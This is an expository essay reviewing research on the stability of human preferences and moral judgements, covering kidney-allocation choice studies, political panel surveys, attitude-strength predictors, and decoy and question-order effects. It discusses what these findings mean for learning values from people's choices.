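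Many people who would rather flip a coin seem to have a leaning, but think it too slight, or the wrong sort of reason, to decide who gets a transplant. In a pilot with 15 questions, participants who could flip a coin did so 30% of the time. If they had been indifferent each time, splitting those flips evenly between the two patients should reproduce the choices of the group that had to choose. An even split would give the more popular patient 77% of the kidneys, but that group gave the same patient 83%.

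### Keeping the repeated answers out of the margin

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, scored the repeated pairs, and compared the margins with response stability. Across the three controversial pairs in Study Two, the rank correlation between margin and stability was 0.54. Almost everyone was perfectly stable on the uncontroversial pairs, so there was little variation to predict.

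This test is partly circular because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made up 12 of the 60 questions in each session.

Boerstler and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling each person's weights so that their squares added up to 1. A logit model can recover only the ratio of margin to noise, so someone who is erratic in general gets small weights on everything. Rescaling removes this difference between steady and erratic people, and the remaining margins describe which pairs are closer than others for a given person. The repeated answers still influence these margins, though probably not by enough to produce a correlation of 0.54 on their own.

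In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) left out the repeated answers entirely. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, with eight features per patient, and six pairs again appeared twice. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when nearly all the features favoured one patient.

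The researchers estimated each person's weights from the non-repeated pairs alone, then used those weights to score the repeated pairs, so the test was out of sample. Response stability was about 4 percentage points higher, on average, for each additional unit of margin. The formula implies that most of this gain comes near indifference and very little where the margin is already large. The association also appeared within each of the six pairs, so it does not just reflect a difference between easy pairs and hard ones. Participants who spread their attention over more features were less stable, as were those who took longer.

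Keswani and colleagues left the margins in raw logit units, so an erratic person has small margins and low stability on every pair. Such people would help create the association even if no individual were steadier on larger margins. Giving each participant a separate baseline in the regression removes part of this effect. The smaller study, by Boerstler and colleagues, removed differences in overall noise but left the repeated answers in, while Keswani and colleagues did the reverse. Neither flaw can easily explain an association that appears in both studies.

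In both cases the researchers used responses to one set of questions to predict responses to another set from the same sessions. They did not try the harder test of using margins estimated in the first week to forecast answers in the second.

The margins may be wrong for people who don't add up weighted features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about two of the controversial pairs, including the one in the table above. One interviewee cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two. For the imaginary participant, that rule would reduce A's margin by 0.8, to 0.4. Other interviewees ignored differences they thought small, counted the points in each patient's favour, or based their decision on a single feature.

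*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds such habits into the scoring. Its models first apply a rule learned from the person's choices, such as a threshold, to each feature, then combine the results in a formula like Bradley-Terry. These models predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier models. If many people use thresholds, the simple weighted sums in the two stability studies contain errors, and such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

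### When the weights move

A preference can also change in ways that six repeated pairs would miss. Someone who starts to care more about criminal records may give the same six answers as before but decide many other cases differently. To look for such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models from two sessions to predict choices on the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the share of predictions on which the two models agree, corrected for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

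Agreement between sessions fell as the time between them increased, with a rank correlation of −0.12. The effect is reliable but small, and the gap accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in rank. It is still the best sign of drift in these data, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally at short and long gaps.

Boerstler and colleagues had concluded more boldly, from a similar comparison, that people changed how they decided between sessions. Their models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%, so on this measure people resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled others. To find out how much disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few answers, the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed list of priorities without error. Models of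 these simulated participants agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs across sessions, and the researchers took the lower agreement among real people as evidence that their way of deciding had changed.

But the simulated people never wavered. A real person with constant weights and ordinary occasion noise would also fall short of 88%, because stray answers would pull the fitted weights in different directions in each session. A fairer comparison would use simulated people with constant weights who waver on close calls as often as the participants did.

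Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on each measure of stability. The two measures were closely related (rank correlation 0.65), so most people were high on both or low on both.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at the start, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at the start, and fewer over time |
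| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with the largest shifts in importance |

The researchers measured how many features people relied on by calculating the entropy of each fitted model, which is zero when only one feature matters and 2.08 when all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions among people with stable answers and stayed high among the rest.

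Every margin depends on these weights. Suppose a person's weight on waiting time is 0.3 in some sessions and 0.9 in others. Her margin on the pair in the table then moves between 1.2 and zero. The average, 0.6, is wrong for both kinds of session, much as a single margin was wrong for the bettor who preferred X in three sessions out of four. Her margin on the uncontroversial pair also moves, from 5.3 to 6.5, but her answer stays the same. A choice with a large margin can therefore survive changes in the weights behind it, as long as those changes are modest or the features mostly favor the same patient.

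It is less clear how much the weights of the 153 people in the last row actually changed. Their answers were noisy, and noisy answers produce unsteady estimates even when the weights are constant. Keswani and colleagues report that shifts in feature importance accumulated strongly over the sessions in this group, with a correlation of 0.74, but their measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up. It went up more in this group than in the others, which is stronger evidence of change, though noise could account for part of that difference too.

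### How well models predict unstable people

Keswani and colleagues also trained several models to predict individual answers. One was a small neural network that scores each patient and compares the scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. Trained on 80% of a person's answers and tested on the rest, it had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on all participants' answers combined. The gap was then 5 points, but only because GPT-2 made more errors for everyone, especially the people who were easiest to predict with individual models.

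Some of this gap was inevitable. If a participant chooses A 77% of the time, even a model with her exact weights will be wrong 23% of the time. The researchers had also sorted people by how inconsistent they were, and the inconsistent ones would be expected to be harder to predict.

A second analysis is harder to explain by noise. The researchers trained the neural network on a single session and tested it on successive batches of ten questions from later sessions. For people unstable on both measures, errors became more frequent as the questions lay further from the training session. This happened with three of the four training sessions, and the remaining result narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was smaller in the other groups. Like the falling agreement between session models, the growing error rate suggests that the way these people weighed the patients had moved.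 (They might also have become more careless as the study wore on, which would produce the same result.)

### Moral learning or noise?

A change in a participant's weights could be an improvement. Keswani and colleagues raise this possibility in their title, and it matters to anyone who trains an AI system on participants' answers. They call a change legitimate when it comes from reflection or more experience with the problem, and arbitrary when it comes from fatigue, lapses of attention or the time of day.

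Even the people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, and it is hard to tell which of at least two plausible explanations is right. They may have grown tired of comparing eight features 60 times a session and begun to look only at the most important one. Or they may have started without a settled view and discovered what they cared about after dozens of cases. Psychologists have long argued that people form many preferences while choosing, instead of consulting ones they already have. The later answers are a better guide to participants' values than the early ones if participants were learning, but a worse guide if they were tired. About two days passed between sessions, so tiredness should have worn off, but boredom with the task might not have.

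Either way, the answers would be stable and the fitted margins large. A participant who reads only the line about years of life gained will be consistent, quick and easy to predict, like the two bettors who always took the safer-looking gamble. So high stability is weak evidence that a person has thought well about who should get the kidney.

After their fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. People with stable answers gave ratings that differed most from the fitted weights, and they apparently claimed to use more features than their choices reflected. They may have taken a shortcut without noticing. But the difference was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when the researchers instead used participants' rankings of the features or their written descriptions.

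Another limitation of response stability is that it ignores the order of the answers. A woman who chooses A in her first five sessions and B in the next five seems to have changed her mind, while one who alternates between A and B throughout seems unable to decide, yet both score 50%. When a person has a reason for changing her answer, the new answer should generally last.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used three tests to check whether changes in judgment on trolley-type dilemmas were reasoned. Within about a week, between 8% and 20% of people crossed from one side of the scale to the other on a given dilemma. The first test was whether these changes persisted. When participants were asked a third time, those who had switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching on it again. The second test was whether reflective and open-minded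 people change their judgments more, and it showed little or no relation. The third test asked participants whether thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds. About 16% said yes, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

Most of the changes therefore don't look like the result of reasoning. The repeated switching is also what we would expect if a dilemma that was a close call for someone in the first week was still one in the third. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misreport the causes of their judgments, and suggest a stronger test in which participants read arguments against their views between sessions.

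In the kidney interviews, some people revised their views for reasons they could state. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their choices. One had said that working hours should not count, but after seeing the pair in the table, began to see working hours as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. For the imaginary participant, raising the weight on working hours from 0.01 to 0.08 would turn a margin of 1.2 for A into one of 0.2 for B. If the survey had recorded only choices, researchers could not have distinguished the interviewee's directed revision from a random slip.

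Some changes may be neither learning nor noise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish between changes that come from learning or reasoning and genuine changes of value, which leave a person no better informed or more rational than before. Someone might gradually come to care more about fairness to those who have waited longest and less about the number of years gained, without having learned a new fact or made a mistake at either time. Such a change could persist, so persistence can help rule out noise but can't show that the later view is better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to identify why an individual's choices changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

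Boerstler and colleagues add that some of the wavering may reflect plain indifference between two patients. The patients, of course, would not be indifferent.

All the participants were laypeople judging invented patients, with no stake in the outcome. Transplant doctors might waver less because they have already settled on principles, or more because they know how much a short description leaves out. The participants who remained may also have been unusually conscientious, since fewer than a third of the 1,410 people in the larger study completed the required three valid sessions.

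The short time span limits the results even more. People who completed all five sessions in the larger study took a little over eight days on average, and the first three sessions took less than four. If drift accumulates at a constant rate, its standard deviation after a year would be more than six times what it was after eight days. Weights that hardly moved during the study could move a long way in a year, possibly far enough to overcome margins that were safe from a week of drift.

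## Political and social attitudes followed over months and years

Political scientists have collected the longest records of repeated answers. In a panel survey, interviewers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, or waves, sometimes years apart. Interviewers asked one early panel of Americans about political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found that many people changed sides between waves almost at random. Moves in one direction nearly cancelled moves in the other, and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which is evidence against drift.

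Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a real opinion that never changes and the rest have no opinion and pick an answer at random each time they are asked. He called these random answers nonattitudes. Eleven years later, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen blamed the questions instead. He estimated that noise from their vague wording accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers. They disagreed about the source of the noise, but neither thought that many people had really changed their minds.

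Their dispute matters for anyone estimating margins. Suppose 25% of people change their answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. Perhaps half of them are flipping coins and the other half never waver. Or perhaps everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly 85% of the time, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 1.8. A third wave wouldn't help, because on either account 62.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. The accounts first diverge with a fourth wave, when 19% of people should have given each answer twice if half are flipping coins, but only 9% if everyone has an opinion. (Converse's questions offered more than two answers, which gives a little more to go on.)

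### Correlations and extreme answers

Noise alone can make a population look changeable. Suppose half the public truly stands at 3 on a seven-point scale and half at 5, and each answer is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Many people would then give different answers in two surveys even if nobody had changed their mind.

| First answer | Share of people | Second answers | Average second answer |
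|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | half 2, half 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | a quarter 2, half 4, a quarter 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 25% | half 4, half 6 | 5 |

The correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.5, because half the variance in the answers comes from true differences between people and half comes from noise. The share from true differences is called the reliability of the question. The observed correlation is the reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's true positions on the two occasions, which here is 1.

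The people who first answered 6 fall by a point on average, and those who answered 2 rise by a point, because of regression to the mean. Noise is more likely to have exaggerated extreme answers than other answers, and it doesn't carry over to the next answer. A researcher who followed only these two groups might wrongly conclude that extreme opinions soften with time. The overall spread stays the same because other people move outward from 4.

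Whether extreme attitudes look stable therefore depends on whether a researcher measures how many points they move or whether they change sides. Extreme answers move predictably toward the middle, but nobody in the example goes from 6 to 2, while someone who answers 4 could be on either side next time. For a preference between two options, the relevant measure is whether people change sides.

If the true positions were 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 5, with the same noise, the correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. So a group with more extreme opinions will show a higher correlation even if its members answer as erratically as everyone else.

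With three waves, a researcher can try to separate noise from drift. Suppose true positions correlate at s from one wave to the next, and each wave depends only on the one before. The observed correlation is then the reliability times s for neighbouring waves, and the reliability times s² for the first and third. If those correlations are 0.50 and 0.45, s is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 and the reliability is 0.50 / 0.9 = 0.56. In Converse's data the two correlations were about equal, so s is near 1 and noise explains almost all of the change in people's answers under this model.

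The method's weak point is its assumption that only the previous wave matters. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* warns that data on media habits often violate this assumption, and that the method can then underestimate reliability and overestimate stability. Someone who stops reading a newspaper for two years and then returns to it has really changed twice, but the method treats the gap as measurement error because her third answer resembles her first.

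### How much changes within minutes

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) avoid the problem with a series of experiments that leave almost no time for change. They repeated identical two-option questions within a single survey, with other questions in between. The questions were usually a choice between two political candidates described by a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time. For comparison, they went back to a 1948 election panel in Elmira, New York, and calculated that between 11% and 33% of people had changed their reported vote choice over a month, depending on how those who dropped out would have answered. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem to be about as inconsistent over a few minutes as over a month.

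Jenke and King reject both of the older explanations. They compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions, and the improvements did not reliably change how often people contradicted themselves. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in people themselves, or occasion noise. People who described themselves as very preoccupied before the survey changed about 34% of their answers, compared with 21% for people with nothing on their minds. Respondents who spent about two seconds on a question were no more consistent than coin flips. Inconsistency fell as they took longer but levelled off at around 22% after ten seconds.

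Achen's explanation may be partly right. Instability was almost zero when people reported their gender and 53% on a long question that asked them to rate their views on environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. Seven options leave more room for answers to change than two, but a question that people struggle to interpret also resembles the vague ones Achen described.

In the same experiments, people contradicted themselves less when the two options differed more, though Jenke and King say the effect was far too small to explain most of the instability. The difference between two candidates only roughly indicates how much more a particular voter values one of them, so a test that measured the strength of each voter's preference might find a stronger effect. In another experiment, Jenke and King told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked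 them to vote for four separate offices. Always choosing A gives the best chance of being right each time, yet 45% of people didn't always choose A. Jenke and King take this as a sign that choice is random even when people know which option is better. But someone who splits four votes made together may be hedging, like the lottery players who paid for a coin flip.

### Changes that last for years

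Because many answers change within minutes, researchers using panel data have to look for changes that persist. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compare two accounts of how people answer. Under active updating, people revise their previous position, and each change becomes the new baseline. Under settled dispositions, people have a fixed tendency, and current events push them away from it only temporarily.

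Suppose a woman rates her agreement that working mothers can be as close to their children as other mothers. On a four-point scale she answers 2 in 2006 and 4 in 2008. Active updating predicts another 4 in 2010, while settled dispositions predict a 3, the average of her earlier answers. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one formula:

predicted y₃ = α + β(φ·y₂ + (1 − φ)·y₁)

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the answers in the three waves. A value of φ near 0.5 means that the two earlier answers are equally informative about the third, as they should be if dispositions are settled. A value closer to 1 means that the second answer is more informative than the first, so at least some people have made changes that lasted. The term β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. A disposition can be settled and still produce nearly random answers, in which case φ is 0.5 and β is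 low.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They used panels from between 2006 and 2014 in which each person was interviewed three times over four years. Most changes in people's answers did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on high-profile issues, and in public behaviour such as going to church. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the survey's panels found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

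Public opinion can change a great deal even if few adults change their minds. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that such shifts come mostly from younger generations replacing older ones.

However, φ does not capture shifts that move everyone equally, because the constant α absorbs them. If an event or argument had moved the whole public one point in the same direction, φ would not reflect this large directed revision. Noise also pulls φ toward 0.5, which makes opinions look more settled than they are. And Kiley and Vaisey compare one question with another, so their results don't show whether the people with the strongest opinions on a question were the ones who kept them.

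### The parts of attitude strength

To test whether strong attitudes are more stable, researchers need to measure strength separately from stability. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, separate the features that define a strong attitude, such as lasting over time and guiding behaviour, from the characteristics that predict those features. Psychologists have proposed about a dozen predictors, which overlap but do not reduce to a single scale.

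Extremity, the distance of an attitude from neutral, is the measure of attitude strength closest to the margin by which a person prefers one option to another. A voter who rates a planned tram line at +3 presumably prefers having it by a wider margin than a voter who rates it at +1. A voter may also be certain that her view is right, regard the issue as important, or hold her view with moral conviction, meaning that she sees the issue as a question of right and wrong. Accessibility is how readily the view comes to mind, and researchers often measure it by how quickly a person answers. An ambivalent voter has reasons or feelings on both sides.

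The margin alone may not predict how stable an ambivalent attitude is. Two voters might both favour the tram line by a margin of one reason, the first with one reason for it and none against, and the second with five for and four against, all of equal weight. If the second voter answers according to whichever three of her reasons come to mind, she will oppose the line about 40% of the time, while the first voter never will. The second voter's answers are much noisier, and a newspaper article that keeps one side fresh in her mind could change them for weeks.

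### Moral conviction and importance

Two psychologists tested moral conviction in five longitudinal studies on 19 topics, from Donald Trump and gun control to coffee. In all, 1,395 people reported their attitudes twice, between two days and two months apart. At the start, they also rated how much each attitude reflected their moral beliefs.

Attitudes with a stronger moral basis were more stable. Among people one standard deviation above the average in moral conviction, a one-point difference in initial attitude predicted a 0.85-point difference in later attitude. Among those one standard deviation below, it predicted a 0.73-point difference. Someone who started 40 points above the average attitude on a 100-point scale would end up about 34 points above it with high moral conviction and about 29 points above it with low. This five-point gap is modest, and moral conviction explained only about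 2% of the variance in later attitudes.

After the psychologists accounted for certainty, ambivalence and other predictors, the association remained statistically reliable in four of the five studies and fell just short of reliability in the fifth, on students' attitudes to alcohol. When a smaller group of those students answered again after a year, the result was similar but somewhat weaker. The association was also specific to particular attitudes, so it doesn't just reflect a type of person who moralises everything and rarely changes. It varied by topic, though, and was clear for Trump and same-sex marriage, uncertain for affirmative action, and reversed for coffee.

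These figures cannot show how much of the difference is lasting change. Most of the studies averaged several ratings of each attitude, which reduces the effect of a stray click, but a person in a bad mood may give low ratings on every item. Moral conviction might reduce this noise, or it might slow drift. Extremity could also contribute to the difference. As in the seven-point example, if people with moral convictions hold more extreme attitudes, their answers will correlate better over time even if moral conviction has no effect.

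Importance has a stranger record. Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, surveyed 477 British adults twice, a month apart, about six ways of avoiding COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering. They tested eight predictors together, and importance had the strongest association with stability. Certainty, moral conviction and feeling well informed also went with more stable attitudes. Conflicted feelings went with less stable ones, as did a gap between thinking a measure useful and finding it unpleasant. How much thought people said they had given to the behaviour made no reliable difference. (That is a warning against treating self-reported reflection as evidence that a preference will last.)

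Four of the five studies of moral conviction measured importance. In those studies, by contrast, importance never predicted greater stability once the other predictors were in the model, and in two of them more important attitudes were less stable. The topics may explain the conflict, since few public issues in the winter of 2020 held people's attention as much as COVID-19 did. The rating scale could also explain it, because someone who gives face coverings the highest rating on every item is likely to call them important and can't rate them any higher later. Conner and colleagues did not include extremity among their eight predictors, so they can't rule this out.

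### Certainty and mixed feelings

Some earlier studies found that people who were more certain of their opinions changed them less, while others found no relation. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, argue that the link between certainty and stability depends on whether a person's feelings are mixed.

Luttrell and colleagues analysed a telephone survey of registered voters in Florida, who were asked early in 1999 and again that June whether they were pro-choice or pro-life on abortion. Voters could also say that they were neutral or didn't know. Of the 418 people who answered both times, 104 gave a different answer in June, including 41 who switched between pro-choice and pro-life. About a quarter therefore changed their answer in four months, which is close to the share Jenke and King found within minutes,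 so much of the change may be noise. Luttrell and colleagues could not measure how much, because each wave included only one question about abortion.

In the first interview, voters rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely correct" and that they sometimes had mixed feelings and beliefs. Among voters with few mixed feelings, each additional point of certainty reduced the odds of a changed answer by about 31%. Among those with many, certainty had no reliable effect, though the estimate leaned toward more change. Among the most certain voters, each additional point of mixed feelings raised the odds of a changed answer by about 54%, while among voters with low certainty the effect was close to zero.

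Three earlier studies by the same researchers, on students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney, found that the pattern fully reversed when attitudes were mixed, with greater certainty predicting more change. The Florida data show only a hint of this reversal. It may have been too small to detect, because most people have made up their minds about abortion and a choice between labels hides small changes. Or the reversal may not exist for attitudes of this kind.

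The pattern fits the amplification hypothesis, which Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) describe in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*. They propose that certainty amplifies whatever tendency an attitude already has, rather than simply making the attitude harder to change, as is usually assumed. In three experiments, greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent attitudes less resistant.

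The voter with nine reasons about the tram line shows how this could work. If she doubts her own judgement, she may give a lukewarm answer whichever reasons come to mind. If she trusts it, she will firmly back the side those reasons favour, so she could be strongly for the tram line in March and strongly against it in July. Certainty may also make her want to resolve the conflict between her reasons, and she could then settle on either side after thinking it over. A value learner that recorded only her certainty in March would wrongly treat her preference as fixed.

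### Whether the margin is enough

The three lines of evidence on what predicts stability differ in topic, interval and method, but the table shows where they agree. Its results for the five studies come from models that include the other predictors.

| Predictor | Five studies, 2 days to 2 months | Conner and colleagues, 1 month | Luttrell and colleagues, 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
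| Moral conviction | More stable in four of five | More stable | Not tested |
| Certainty | More stable in four of five | More stable | More stable when feelings were not mixed |
| Ambivalence | Less stable in one of five | Less stable | Less stable |
| Importance | Less stable in two of four | Most strongly tied to stability | Not tested |

The first row is the main obstacle to an answer. None of these researchers tested extremity, the nearest equivalent of the margin, against certainty and moral conviction, so they can't show whether the margin is enough by itself or how much of the other predictors' apparent effect is due to it. A better panel study would measure all these predictors at the start and count how many people change sides and stay there.

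On present evidence, the margin, or how far someone's attitude is from neutral, is probably a good guide to whether they will be on the same side next month, because someone far from neutral has to change more to switch sides. Taking certainty into account should improve the prediction when a person's reasons all point the same way, but could make it worse when they don't. Moral conviction improves the prediction a little more. Asking whether a person has mixed feelings seems the most useful addition, because the answer affects how to interpret their certainty and moral conviction.

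Even attitudes that meet every condition might give way to the right argument. In one experiment, psychologists led some participants to see their attitude as a moral one, and this alone made them harder to persuade, apparently without making them more certain. Other researchers found that people with moral convictions were more resistant than others to practical arguments but not to moral ones, and a further study of several topics found no extra resistance. A voter who opposes the tram line because it would displace poor tenants may ignore figures about journey times but change her mind if she hears that those tenants would gain most from it. The panel studies didn't record the arguments their participants heard between waves, so they can't show how often this happens, or how organised discussion affects convictions that people say they would never trade.

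## Decoys, question order and false feedback

Unlike a panel survey, an experiment can apply a single known influence and show whose preferences change. The cleanest tests use influences that give people no good reason to change their minds, such as an extra option that hardly anyone wants, a different order of questions, or a false report of what the person chose a minute ago. If a large margin between options protects a preference against anything besides noise, it should protect against these.

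### An extra option that nobody wants

Simonson and Tversky offered one group of people a choice between $6 and a nice pen. According to *Deviations of rational choice*, 64% took the money and 36% the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% did, but the nice pen's share rose to 46% and the money's fell to 52%. This shift toward the nice pen is called the attraction effect. The less attractive pen is a decoy, clearly worse than the nice pen (the target) but not clearly worse than the money (the competitor).

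Under Bradley-Terry, the odds between the nice pen and the money depend only on the strengths of those two options. Yet the odds in favour of the pen rose by a factor of about 1.6. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* also discusses a weaker principle called regularity, which holds that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose an existing one. Every random utility model obeys regularity as long as the new option doesn't change the other utilities. If the pen really gained ten points, the decoy must have shifted how people valued the pen and the money, or how they compared them, in the pen's favour.

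Suppose a decoy always multiplies the odds of choosing its target by 1.5, however strong the original preference. The table shows how often a person would choose A over B when the decoy favors A and when it favors B.

| Margin in favour of A (logit) | A chosen when the decoy favours A | A chosen when the decoy favours B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2 | 91.7% | 83.1% | 8.6 points |
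| 4 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 1.5 points |

The push is about 0.4 units in every row, but at a margin of 4 it hardly affects the choices. So decoys could work less well on strong preferences even if people with strong preferences are just as easy to influence, because the same push has a larger margin to overcome.

### Buying gasoline

In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tested whether the effect survives a few seconds of thought. Participants in Grenoble had a budget to buy a fixed amount of gasoline and kept whatever they did not spend. They saw the quantity and price of each offer, but not the price per litre. The target might be 2 litres for €2.40, the decoy 2 litres for €2.70 and the competitor 1.5 litres for €1.71. The decoy is easy to recognise as a worse deal than the target because it costs more for the same quantity, but it takes some arithmetic to find that the competitor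 is the cheapest per litre, at €1.14.

Participants had 20 seconds per screen and could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random, and the offer selected at that moment counted. If a participant had not yet selected anything by then, the computer chose an offer for them, possibly the decoy. Participants therefore had an incentive to select a reasonable offer early and correct it later.

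In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's advantage peaked at about 25 percentage points within the first several seconds and fell nearly to zero by the end. Most of the fall came from people revising their first choice, typically about four seconds after making it. The rest came from slower participants, who were less swayed by the decoy to begin with. In the second experiment, with 198 people, nearly all non-students, the advantage fell to about a third of its peak.

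In the first experiment, the effect stayed large only when the target and the competitor cost the same per litre, presumably because participants who did the arithmetic found no reason to switch. In the second experiment, the effect declined at equal prices too. This weakens the evidence that a decoy's influence survives reflection only when the choice is close.

A more serious limitation is that the task had right answers. People's preference for cheap fuel never changed, but with time they became better at working out which offer was cheapest. Someone choosing between Lisbon and Porto can't divide one number by another to learn which city she prefers, and she may stop thinking once an answer feels good enough. Gaudeul and Crosetto say it is an open question whether the same rise and fall would appear in choices based on people's own preferences. They also acknowledge that their payment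 rule may have encouraged quick, provisional clicks on the target.

### Decoys and people's own preferences

Choices between gambles are closer to matters of taste. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) varied how much the target and the competitor differed in expected value. In their first experiment, one pair consisted of a 20% chance of 40 points and a 32% chance of 25 points, each worth 8 points on average. The decoy had a reliable effect when the two expected values were equal or differed by 3 points, but not when they differed by 6 or 9.

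In a second experiment, with gambles described in words, the effect shrank steadily as the gap widened. It was still detectable when one gamble was worth twice as much as the other and disappeared when it was worth four times as much. When grids of coloured squares represented the gambles, a small effect remained even at four times the value. (Some of these results depend on leaving out participants who often picked the decoy.)

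The pattern resembles the table above, but expected value is only a proxy for the margin. One pair offered an 83% chance of 12 points or a 42% chance of 48. The second gamble is worth about twice as much on average, but a cautious person might still find the choice close. The effects that Farmer and colleagues found at large gaps could have come mainly from cautious people. A stronger test would first estimate each person's utilities from other choices, as in the card game.

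It may also be reasonable to pay some attention to a decoy. Suppose a person can rank the gambles by chance of winning and by prize, but can't judge their overall value accurately. The target beats the decoy on both, which leaves three possible rankings of overall value: target, decoy, competitor; target, competitor, decoy; or competitor, target, decoy. The target comes before the competitor in two of the three, so if the rankings are equally likely, the decoy is evidence that the target is worth more. On this account, the attraction effect occurs because people are unsure of their own valuations, and when the difference in value is large enough to be obvious, the decoy tells them nothing useful and their choice is protected.

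Outside the laboratory, decoys seem to have much less influence. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) report that the effect typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a numerical quality rating. They also failed to replicate five less stylised decoy studies, including work by Simonson and Tversky, so the pen example is more useful for explaining the effect than for estimating its size. Averages can also hide differences between people. In an experiment in *Attraction to similar options*, 38 participants chose the target 52% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. Only seven individually departed from chance, and two of those favoured the competitor.

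Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, using 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They picked out pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, that shoppers bought about equally often. When one wine of a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines available, shoppers' preference shifted toward it by roughly 1%. The shift was far smaller among people who bought wine often.

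Frequent buyers may resist decoys because they have stronger preferences, or because they buy the same bottle out of habit without comparing it with the rest of the shelf. Habit can protect a choice from a decoy even when the buyer hardly cares which wine she drinks.

In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood tried to create settled preferences within an experiment. Online workers chose between counting jobs, such as three screens of 16 shapes or two screens of 24. In some rounds they had to do the job they picked. Workers who started with rounds where they only chose split about equally between a longer, easier job and a shorter, harder one. Once they had to do the jobs, only 34% chose the longer one. Workers who started by doing the jobs still preferred the shorter one in later rounds where they only chose.

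If decoys affect only people without settled preferences, their influence should have faded. Liu and Trueblood conclude that it did not, although the decoys reduced their target's share instead of increasing it as usual. This reversal was slight for decoys that were worse than the target and much stronger for decoys that made the target a compromise between two extremes.

The second result may reflect a stable preference. Someone who always wants the fewest screens will choose three screens of 16 over four of 12. If two screens of 24 become available, she will choose those instead of the three, which are now the middle option. The measure counts this as a context effect, though her priorities haven't changed. Liu and Trueblood propose that experience taught people how much weight to give each feature. The preferences people learned were also fairly weak on average. A split of 66% to 34% corresponds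 to a logit margin of about 0.65 for the group, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a decoy would affect a strong preference.

### The order of moral cases

People also judge moral cases differently depending on what they have just read. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley may judge diverting the trolley toward one person more harshly than someone who considers the diversion first. Two researchers reported in 2012 and 2015 that the order of cases affects even professional ethicists with doctorates in philosophy, and that it can influence which abstract principles people later endorse.

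Training evidently does not remove the order effect. But philosophers write trolley cases to set strong considerations against each other, so many are close calls even for an expert. An ethicist whose answer about diverting the trolley depends on question order might give the same answer in any order about whether to push a man for fun. To test whether stronger judgements are less affected by question order, researchers would have to include clear cases as well as hard ones and ask people how strongly they hold each judgement.

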